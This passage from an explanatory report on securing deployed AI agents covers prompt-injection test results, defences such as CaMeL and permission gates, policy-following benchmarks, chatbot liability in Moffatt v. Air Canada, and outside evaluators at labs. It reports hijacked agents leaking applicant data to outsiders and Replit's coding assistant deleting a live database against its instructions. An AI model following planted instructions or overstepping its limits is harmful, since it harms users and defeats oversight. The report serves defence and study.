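| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because outsiders don't know the exact setup and repeated failures might expose them. The test still gives reason not to treat a low score on old attacks as a property of the model.

The probes blocked about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without the probes, and the attacks that succeeded may be the same ones the probes miss. If so, a content filter adds less protection as the model improves, even though some attacks still get past both.

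The test also showed that a safeguard against misuse can make hijacking easier. To keep users from getting dangerous help, Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in this test, and every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, since the cybersecurity classifier could have diverted the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

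### Whether anyone can solve the problem

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams that target people. The company's automated attacker runs on its most advanced models, so the attacker improves as they do. Outside attackers can also use better models, but they lack OpenAI's access to the target's private reasoning.

David C reached a similar conclusion the same month. He expects developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

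Models have become much more resistant since then, but the evidence doesn't contradict either forecast. In the September tests, attackers that had practised on the scenarios succeeded against every Claude model in at least one coding scenario and at least one computer-use scenario.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Injection detectors, including those in BELLS-O, and more resistant models are meant to stop the assistant from following planted instructions. A deployer can also prepare for the assistant sometimes following them by reducing the damage that results (L in the value formula). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents the strictest version of this idea, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

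David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than its user would give the stranger.

| Limit | Example for the email assistant | What an attacker might still do | What the user gives up |
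|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can open only the folder a task needs | Misuse that folder | Tasks that need wider access |
| Separating private data from outward actions | The part that reads private mail can't send anything | Distort a summary | Fully automatic replies |
| Sandbox | Its code runs in isolation and reaches only approved services | Leak data through an approved service | Time spent configuring each new tool |
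| Typed tool | Sending takes a recipient and a text, and code checks the recipient | Change the text | Automatic messages to new contacts |
| Confirmation | The user approves each message | Get past an inattentive user | Time and attention |

Typed tools make the other limits easier to enforce. If an agent acts by writing commands for a general-purpose command line, the harness receives only text, and ordinary code may not be able to predict what the command will do. A dedicated email tool has a separate field for the recipient, so a short program can check whether the recipient is in the user's address book.

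Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on recognising an attack. Suppose 1,000 planted emails fool the model. A detector that catches 95% of them still lets 50 succeed. If the assistant can send messages only to the user's contacts, none of the 1,000 can make it send files directly to a stranger, however cleverly they are written. They could still make it send a colleague false information.

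### Separating the plan from the data

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. In one of the design patterns, the assistant commits to a plan before it looks at the calendar. The plan is to read today's entries and send one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, because the plan is already fixed, but it can change what the email says.

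CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also controls the information that moves between the steps. It uses two models and some ordinary software:

- A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program for the task.
- A quarantined model reads the emails or calendar entries and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools, so instructions planted in an email can't make it send anything.
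- The software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes policies, written as ordinary code, that check these labels before each tool call and allow or deny the call. If the program is about to send a confidential report to an address that came from a stranger's email, the labels show that the address isn't approved to receive it. The policy can then block the message, whether or not the stranger's email looks suspicious.

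*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the test's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, so the user loses about one in 12 of the tasks the agent could otherwise do.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, but the text then reached another agent as part of its instructions. That agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents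 through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with the new design. They tested only whether attackers could change the agents' actions, and left out the policies that control where data may go.

### What the limits cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't measure lost tasks, but their case studies show where to expect them. They think fixing the plan in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because an email's content should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Even a request to answer a message using recent correspondence follows a predictable sequence in which the assistant reads the message, searches the mailbox and writes a reply.

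These designs limit an agent that answers questions from a database more severely. It normally looks at the first results to decide whether it needs another query, which it can't do if the planning model isn't allowed to see them. An assistant that organises files is similarly limited when each command depends on what the previous one found. A user who says "deal with whatever is in my inbox" wants the agent to choose its actions based on what the emails say, which these designs prevent.

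Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents using their design completed fewer tasks than unprotected agents, but the difference tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Stronger models are better at writing a complete plan without seeing the data. This safeguard therefore differs from many harness components, which become a burden as models improve.

### Which limits age

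User confirmation works worst when an agent asks for it often. In an earlier account of its permission gate, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of these actions were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's paid testers grew less attentive as a session went on, and a more capable agent that works for hours will produce more prompts.

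People also switch the permission prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off completely.

Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably rejected plans because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger, but they did read the plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes another way to save people's attention. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

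Using a second model instead of a person to check an agent's actions solves fatigue. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of tries when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked its actions. None of 720 tries succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's gate, though these attacks, too, had been developed against Opus 4.7.

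Anthropic suggests that such a gate can replace some dedicated tools, but only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work. It says dedicated tools may still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions. The gate's error rates support that caution. In a test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the first version Anthropic described missed 5.7%. When it missed real dangerous actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions the gate should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. But the gate is still a model, so a hard deny works only if the gate recognises that a command would do one of these things.

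A recipient check in code applies the same rule every time, and persuasive text can't change it. But the rule can become outdated, for instance when the user wants the assistant to write to new customers, and then somebody has to loosen it. Sandboxes need similar upkeep. Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. As models improve, deployers will want their agents to do more, so the pressure to grant wider permissions will grow even if no attacker finds a way through the old ones.

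## Enforcing a deployer's own rules

Besides its 30-day and $200 refund limits, the online shop requires its AI to show customers only their own orders, avoid legal questions, and tell everyone that it is an AI. No lab could train these rules into a general-purpose model, because other shops have different ones.

A deployer can state its rules in the system prompt, but the model may still break them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the deployer later has to show that it followed a rule, the prompt proves only that the model was instructed to follow it.

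A shop that doesn't want to rely on the prompt alone can give the written rule to a separate detector, which judges each message or action against it. The shop can also turn the rule into ordinary code that runs before an action takes effect. A prompt can include any rule the shop can put into words. Code applies a rule the same way every time, but it can only check things a program can measure.

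### How well models follow a written policy

The best-known tests come from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In its τ-bench, released in 2024, one model acts as a support agent and another as the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and in some tasks it has to refuse a request. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent passes a task in the second version, τ²-bench, only if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets certain written conditions.

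Leading models get almost perfect scores on parts of that test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the phone-company tasks. In March 2026 Sierra added a much harder set, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe in *τ-Knowledge*. The agent works for a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

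The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when models had exactly the documents each task needed, the best result was only 39.7%, so poor searching did not cause most failures. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, about twice GPT-5.2's March result.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent completed the same task on all four of its tries. No model did so on more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, the figure would be about 0.4%, so agents handled some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. A shop customer who is refused could ask again.

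Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes getting the same result each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, consistency improved quickly in newer models, but the questions were much easier.

Zapier, a company that connects business software, has a test that counts broken rules separately from unfinished work. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to announce a $156,000 sale to the right teams. An outdated record points to a vice president, whom the agent must not notify.

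In April 2026, *AutomationBench* reported that the best models scored below 10%. By September, GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's leaderboard, *AutomationBench-AA*, gives partial credit for unfinished work but zero for any task in which the model breaks a rule. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%, and it completes about 94% of objectives when broken rules are ignored. These figures suggest that it broke a rule in about one task in six, assuming it completed the usual share of objectives in those tasks.

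The small model Gemma 3 12B has no violations, almost certainly because it gets so little done. A model that takes more actions has more chances to break a rule, so violations can increase with capability before they decrease.

These workflows are far harder than a kettle refund, so the shop should expect fewer breaches. But a test that checks only the final records will miss some of them. *CXBench* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the correct outcome without following the procedure, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

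### Detectors that read a policy

Detectors such as Llama Guard look mainly for fixed categories of harm. A policy-reading detector receives the deployer's rules along with the conversation, so the deployer can change what it flags by editing the rules instead of retraining a model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model judged content against several policies at once and got credit only if it was right on all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%. The model OpenAI built it from scored 32.5%, and the much bigger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

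OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, which would suit a deployer that has just written a new rule. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. It also finds this kind of detector too slow and expensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its own internal version checks.

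*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller detector of the same name, trained on 40,000 invented policies with rules such as "Do not give discounts" and a 60-day limit on returns. The paper tests it on 543 handcrafted conversations using the F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most violations and most of its alarms are real. DynaGuard scored 73.1%, slightly above GPT-4o-mini at 70.1%. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary harm filter, scored 13.1%, so a deployer shouldn't expect such a filter to enforce business rules.

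DynaGuard can also output an explanation of what was wrong with a reply, which the model can use to correct it. On an instruction-following test, these explanations raised a small model's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%.

Both detectors did much worse on a harder test in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to list exactly which rules a conversation broke, across 1,000 conversations paired with policies of about 16 to 33 rules. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything in fictional concepts that no model could know from training.

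| System | Rules judged | Independent rules | With exceptions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Requiring an exact list of the broken rules is a strict standard. A system that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about half the time. The average conversation also broke at least five rules, so a detector could be right to block it even if it named the wrong ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many breaches a detector would miss in the shop, where most conversations break no rules.

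They are better evidence of what makes a policy hard to apply. gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions very poorly when it read the whole policy, but its performance recovered when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged for it. So the shop could, for example, put "no refunds after 30 days" and the exception for recalled products into a single rule. Judging rules separately costs more, since a policy with 29 rules needs 29 checks per conversation.

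Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. The models also applied exceptions just because one phrase resembled the condition. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 a lot with the harder policies but little with independent rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), detectors that reasoned before answering beat those that didn't by 3–4% on custom policies.

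Detectors that check actions also allow some invalid actions and block some valid ones. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checked an airline agent's proposed changes. The model accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and the booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. In another case, the model blocked a valid change because it didn't accept "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" as a confirmation.

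### Amazon's topic filter and logic check

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers two ways to enforce a customer's own rules in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. With denied topics, the customer describes a subject and Bedrock blocks prompts and replies about it, as Trend Micro's *Configure Topic Deny Policies for Bedrock Guardrails* explains. This could keep the shop's assistant away from legal questions, but it is unsuitable for enforcing the refund limit because a $190 refund and a $210 refund are the same topic.

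Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to compare a reply with a policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) gives the example of HR policies that depend on an employee's tenure, location and performance. The shop's rule might grant a refund if an item arrived damaged and was delivered at most 30 days ago. If a reply says that a kettle delivered 45 days ago still qualifies, the check can show why that contradicts the rule. If the reply promises a refund without mentioning the delivery date, the check can identify the unstated assumption.

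AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow the defined rules. The logic may be that rigorous, but software first has to translate both the policy and the reply from ordinary language into logical statements, and if it makes a mistake, the check tests the wrong statements. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

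### What a check in code removes

Suppose the model obeys all the shop's rules in 99.9% of conversations, so 100 out of 100,000 contain a breach. Of these, 40 are refunds above $200 that no colleague approved, 35 are smaller refunds to customers who didn't deserve them, and 25 are replies that give legal advice. These figures are invented.

A few lines of code in the refund tool can compare each amount with the limit and stop all 40 oversized refunds. The code won't catch the 35 undeserved ones, because it can't tell whether a kettle was cracked on arrival. Judging that means weighing the customer's description and perhaps a photo. The model can do this for a $45 kettle, and a colleague can do it for larger refunds.

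A detector might catch 20 of the 25 replies with legal advice (80%) and wrongly flag about 300 harmless conversations (0.3%). If each false alarm costs $1, the shop pays about $15 for every breach it prevents, plus the cost of running the detector. That is worth paying if bad legal advice could lead to a lawsuit, but not if the rule only forbids slang.

The check on the refund tool also doesn't control what the model writes to customers. If a reply promises a $250 refund and the tool then blocks it, the shop may still owe the money, as Air Canada did after its chatbot misstated a policy. So the limit belongs in the prompt as well, and an output check can look for promised amounts above $200.

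Coded rules can be wrong too. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing rules about what agents may do, and tests it on 67 systematically altered versions of a policy. Five of the alterations let the agent do too much, 22 blocked legitimate work, and two did both. A trial run can succeed without revealing that a rule blocks legitimate work, because the run may never reach the blocked task. Coded rules still have an advantage over prompts, because a programmer who finds an error can fix it for every future case, while rewording a prompt only makes the error less likely.

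### Choosing between prompt, detector and code

| Rule | Where to enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $200 need a colleague | Code | Several smaller refunds, unless the code adds them up |
| Customers see only their own orders | Code that takes the identity from the login | Someone uses a stolen account |
| Customers learn that an AI is answering | Code that inserts a fixed sentence | The customer doesn't read it |
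| The agent asks before it processes a return | Code that waits for the customer to press a button | The customer presses it without reading |
| No legal advice | Prompt and detector | Borderline questions |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | Prompt, with a person for expensive items | False claims, unclear photos |
| Friendly tone, no slang | Prompt | An occasional lapse |

A rule belongs in code if a program can measure everything the rule depends on and a breach would do enough harm to justify writing and maintaining the check. If applying the rule means understanding language, a detector is worth adding when the breaches it prevents would do more harm than its false alarms. Other rules can stay in the prompt alone. Rules enforced by code or a detector should usually be in the prompt too, so that the model can explain them and doesn't keep proposing actions that will be rejected.

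Deployers who have to prove compliance have another reason to enforce their rules in code. A log entry can show the amount, the limit and the colleague who approved the refund. A detector's explanation is weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy it was supposed to apply.

As models follow instructions better, the need for detectors falls most. If a new model makes every kind of breach ten times rarer, the shop's detector prevents two cases of legal advice instead of 20 but still raises about 300 false alarms, so the cost of each prevented breach rises to about $150. Many rules about wording and topics could then move back to the prompt. The refund check would stop four oversized refunds instead of 40. But it costs almost nothing to run and never blocks a refund within the limit,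 so the shop has little reason to remove it.

If the shop trusts the better model with refunds of up to $2,000, some rules that were safe to leave in the prompt may need a stronger check. Better models can also make code quicker to write. A model might take a few minutes to program a rule about bulk discounts that nobody had time to code before. The shop would still need to test that the code allows the right orders and blocks the wrong ones.

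## Records, liability and independent checks

A deployer that follows its own rules may still have to prove that it does to a customer, a court, a regulator or an insurer. Even with a better model, that takes a record of what happened, a named party who is accountable for it, and an outsider who can check.

### Why rare errors still need proof

A low error rate doesn't show whether the assistant made an error in a particular disputed conversation. Suppose that, in every million chats, the shop's assistant wrongly promises a refund to 10 customers, and another 20 falsely say that it did. If everyone who got a false promise complains, the shop receives 30 complaints, a third of them justified. If a new model makes a tenth as many false promises, the shop receives 21 complaints, of which one is justified. Staff then have more reason to disbelieve every complaint, so the one customer who is right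 will find it harder to get the money. These figures are invented, but they show why the need for a record falls much more slowly than the number of errors.

The model's explanation isn't independent evidence, so the harness should write the log. Typed tools make that log easier to read. The log should also include the instructions and policy documents in force at the time. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model broke the shop's 30-day rule or followed a rule that the shop changed a week later.

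A log that only the shop controls is weak evidence in the shop's favour, because the shop could have edited it. One cheap remedy is to email customers a transcript when the chat ends, so both sides have a copy.

### What Air Canada could not prove

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, is the best-known dispute over a chatbot's answer. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Over months of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words",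 but the two sides couldn't agree.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt, the customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

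Much of the case depended on who had kept evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but didn't supply them, so that defence failed. It also denied Moffatt's figures without giving any of its own. Rivers inferred that any evidence the airline held would not have helped it, and accepted Moffatt's estimate that the bereavement fare was $380 each way. On that basis, the damages were $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

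The ruling doesn't make a company liable for every mistake, because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Another company could use its test results, filters and record of corrected errors to argue that it took reasonable care. It might still lose, since Rivers also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website.

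### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers largely agree on the result but warn against reading too much into it. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes. Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. The reasoning would also apply to a much better model, because it depends on whose website gave the answer.

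Two American cases, neither based on *Moffatt*, suggest where the limits of liability may lie. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Moffatt had relied on the answer and lost money. A disclaimer may therefore help a company when the reader has reason to doubt the text, but customers have much less reason to doubt what a shop tells them about its own policy.

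The other case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns suppliers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California decided that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The decision did not settle whether Workday was liable. If the theory succeeds, a vendor whose product makes decisions may be liable for them alongside the deployer.

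### What the law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act sets out duties in advance instead of waiting for a dispute. The heaviest ones apply to high-risk systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A chat assistant for kettle refunds wouldn't normally count, but a model that screens the shop's job applicants would. Article 26 requires the deployer of such a system to:

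- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before using it in the workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

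These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. COBALT, a law firm, says the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. Those include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, so the kettle shop must already do this.

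Six months is short for a legal dispute. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the chat. Air Canada knew about the disagreement within three months and could have saved the log, but a deployer that hears of a problem later may already have deleted the evidence.

The Act covers records and responsibility, but most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need an outside check before they are sold. The company that supplies the system assesses its own compliance, and regulators can inspect it later.

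Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test software for bias if it substantially assists decisions on hiring or promotion. The employer must have had the software audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

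Enforcement has been weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Many of the other employers may not have used the software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover it, and outsiders can't tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

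### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Many business insurance policies were written before language models existed and don't mention them, so insurers and customers can't be sure what is covered. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. If a shop's insurer adopts such wording, the shop would have to pay for the next false promise itself.

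Other companies sell insurance made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays if the system does worse than it did at the start, for instance if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that a single wrong answer like Air Canada's would not be enough for a claim. The policy therefore depends on test results and logs, because without them nobody could show that performance had fallen.

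The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent fail, such as by jailbreaking it or getting it to misuse a tool. The tests must be repeated at least every three months. An insurer has to pay claims when the standard fails to prevent losses, so in theory it has a stronger reason than most certifiers to insist on safeguards that work.

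No public evidence shows that companies certified under AIUC-1 have lower losses, and gathering it may take years. Suppose 1% of uncertified companies have a serious AI loss each year and certification halves that. An insurer would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Even then, the difference could arise because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Until claims accumulate, an insurer can protect itself with exclusions and low payout limits without knowing which safeguards work.

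### Outside evaluators at the labs

An auditor of the shop can inspect its refund log but not how the lab trained and tested the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model isn't enough either. Serious failures can occur inside a lab long before release, and many risks depend as much on the controls around a model, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers every place it runs, as on the model itself. In autumn 2026, two labs began letting outsiders in to examine such things.

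Anthropic went first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI agents, had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

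OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce lists its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

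| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
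| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

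In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, although its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

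A METR assessment from the same period shows how much redactions can remove. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

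A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) replied for the company on 4 December that it couldn't share the full report or the missing information because the details could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public now has METR's assessment as well as Anthropic's own account, but still has to trust METR.

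METR has shown some willingness to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have social ties to the labs that would disqualify a financial auditor, and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies it assesses. These funding rules address part of the complaint about independence but not the complaint about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement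 to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but bank examiners have legal authority. A company can also easily refuse voluntary access, as Anthropic had done a month earlier with British testers, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

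The shop's customers would learn little about their refunds from even a perfect check of the lab. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness, EconoTimes reports. The shop's refund limit is in its harness, so someone has to check the limit separately.

### Required safeguards and effective ones

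The usual objection to these measures is that the paperwork can continue after the protection has stopped. In the value formula, an effective safeguard gets its value from the losses it prevents, p·d·L. A required safeguard also spares the deployer a fine, a lost contract or a higher premium, and that saving may not depend on whether the safeguard catches anything.

When failures were down to 1 in 100,000 and cost $50 each, the shop's filter lost $2,625 over a million requests. If an insurer takes $5,000 off the premium after checking only that a filter exists, the shop gains $2,375 by keeping it. But the shop would gain $4,900 by setting the filter so loosely that it never flags anything, because the false alarms would disappear and only the $100 running cost would remain.

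Human oversight has the same weakness. A shop can assign a trained clerk to approve every refund, and keep a perfect log of the approvals, while the clerk clicks without reading. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a log of those sessions would have shown a person approving each of those commands.

A better requirement would measure d. The shop could slip 100 simulated fraudulent refunds into the clerk's queue each quarter and report how many the clerk stopped. Regular attack testing under AIUC-1 is closer to this than New York's audit, which an employer can satisfy whatever the result. Deployers will learn to pass any fixed test, though, so the simulated cases have to keep changing. Rules could also let deployers remove a filter once their records show that the failures have become too rare to justify keeping it.

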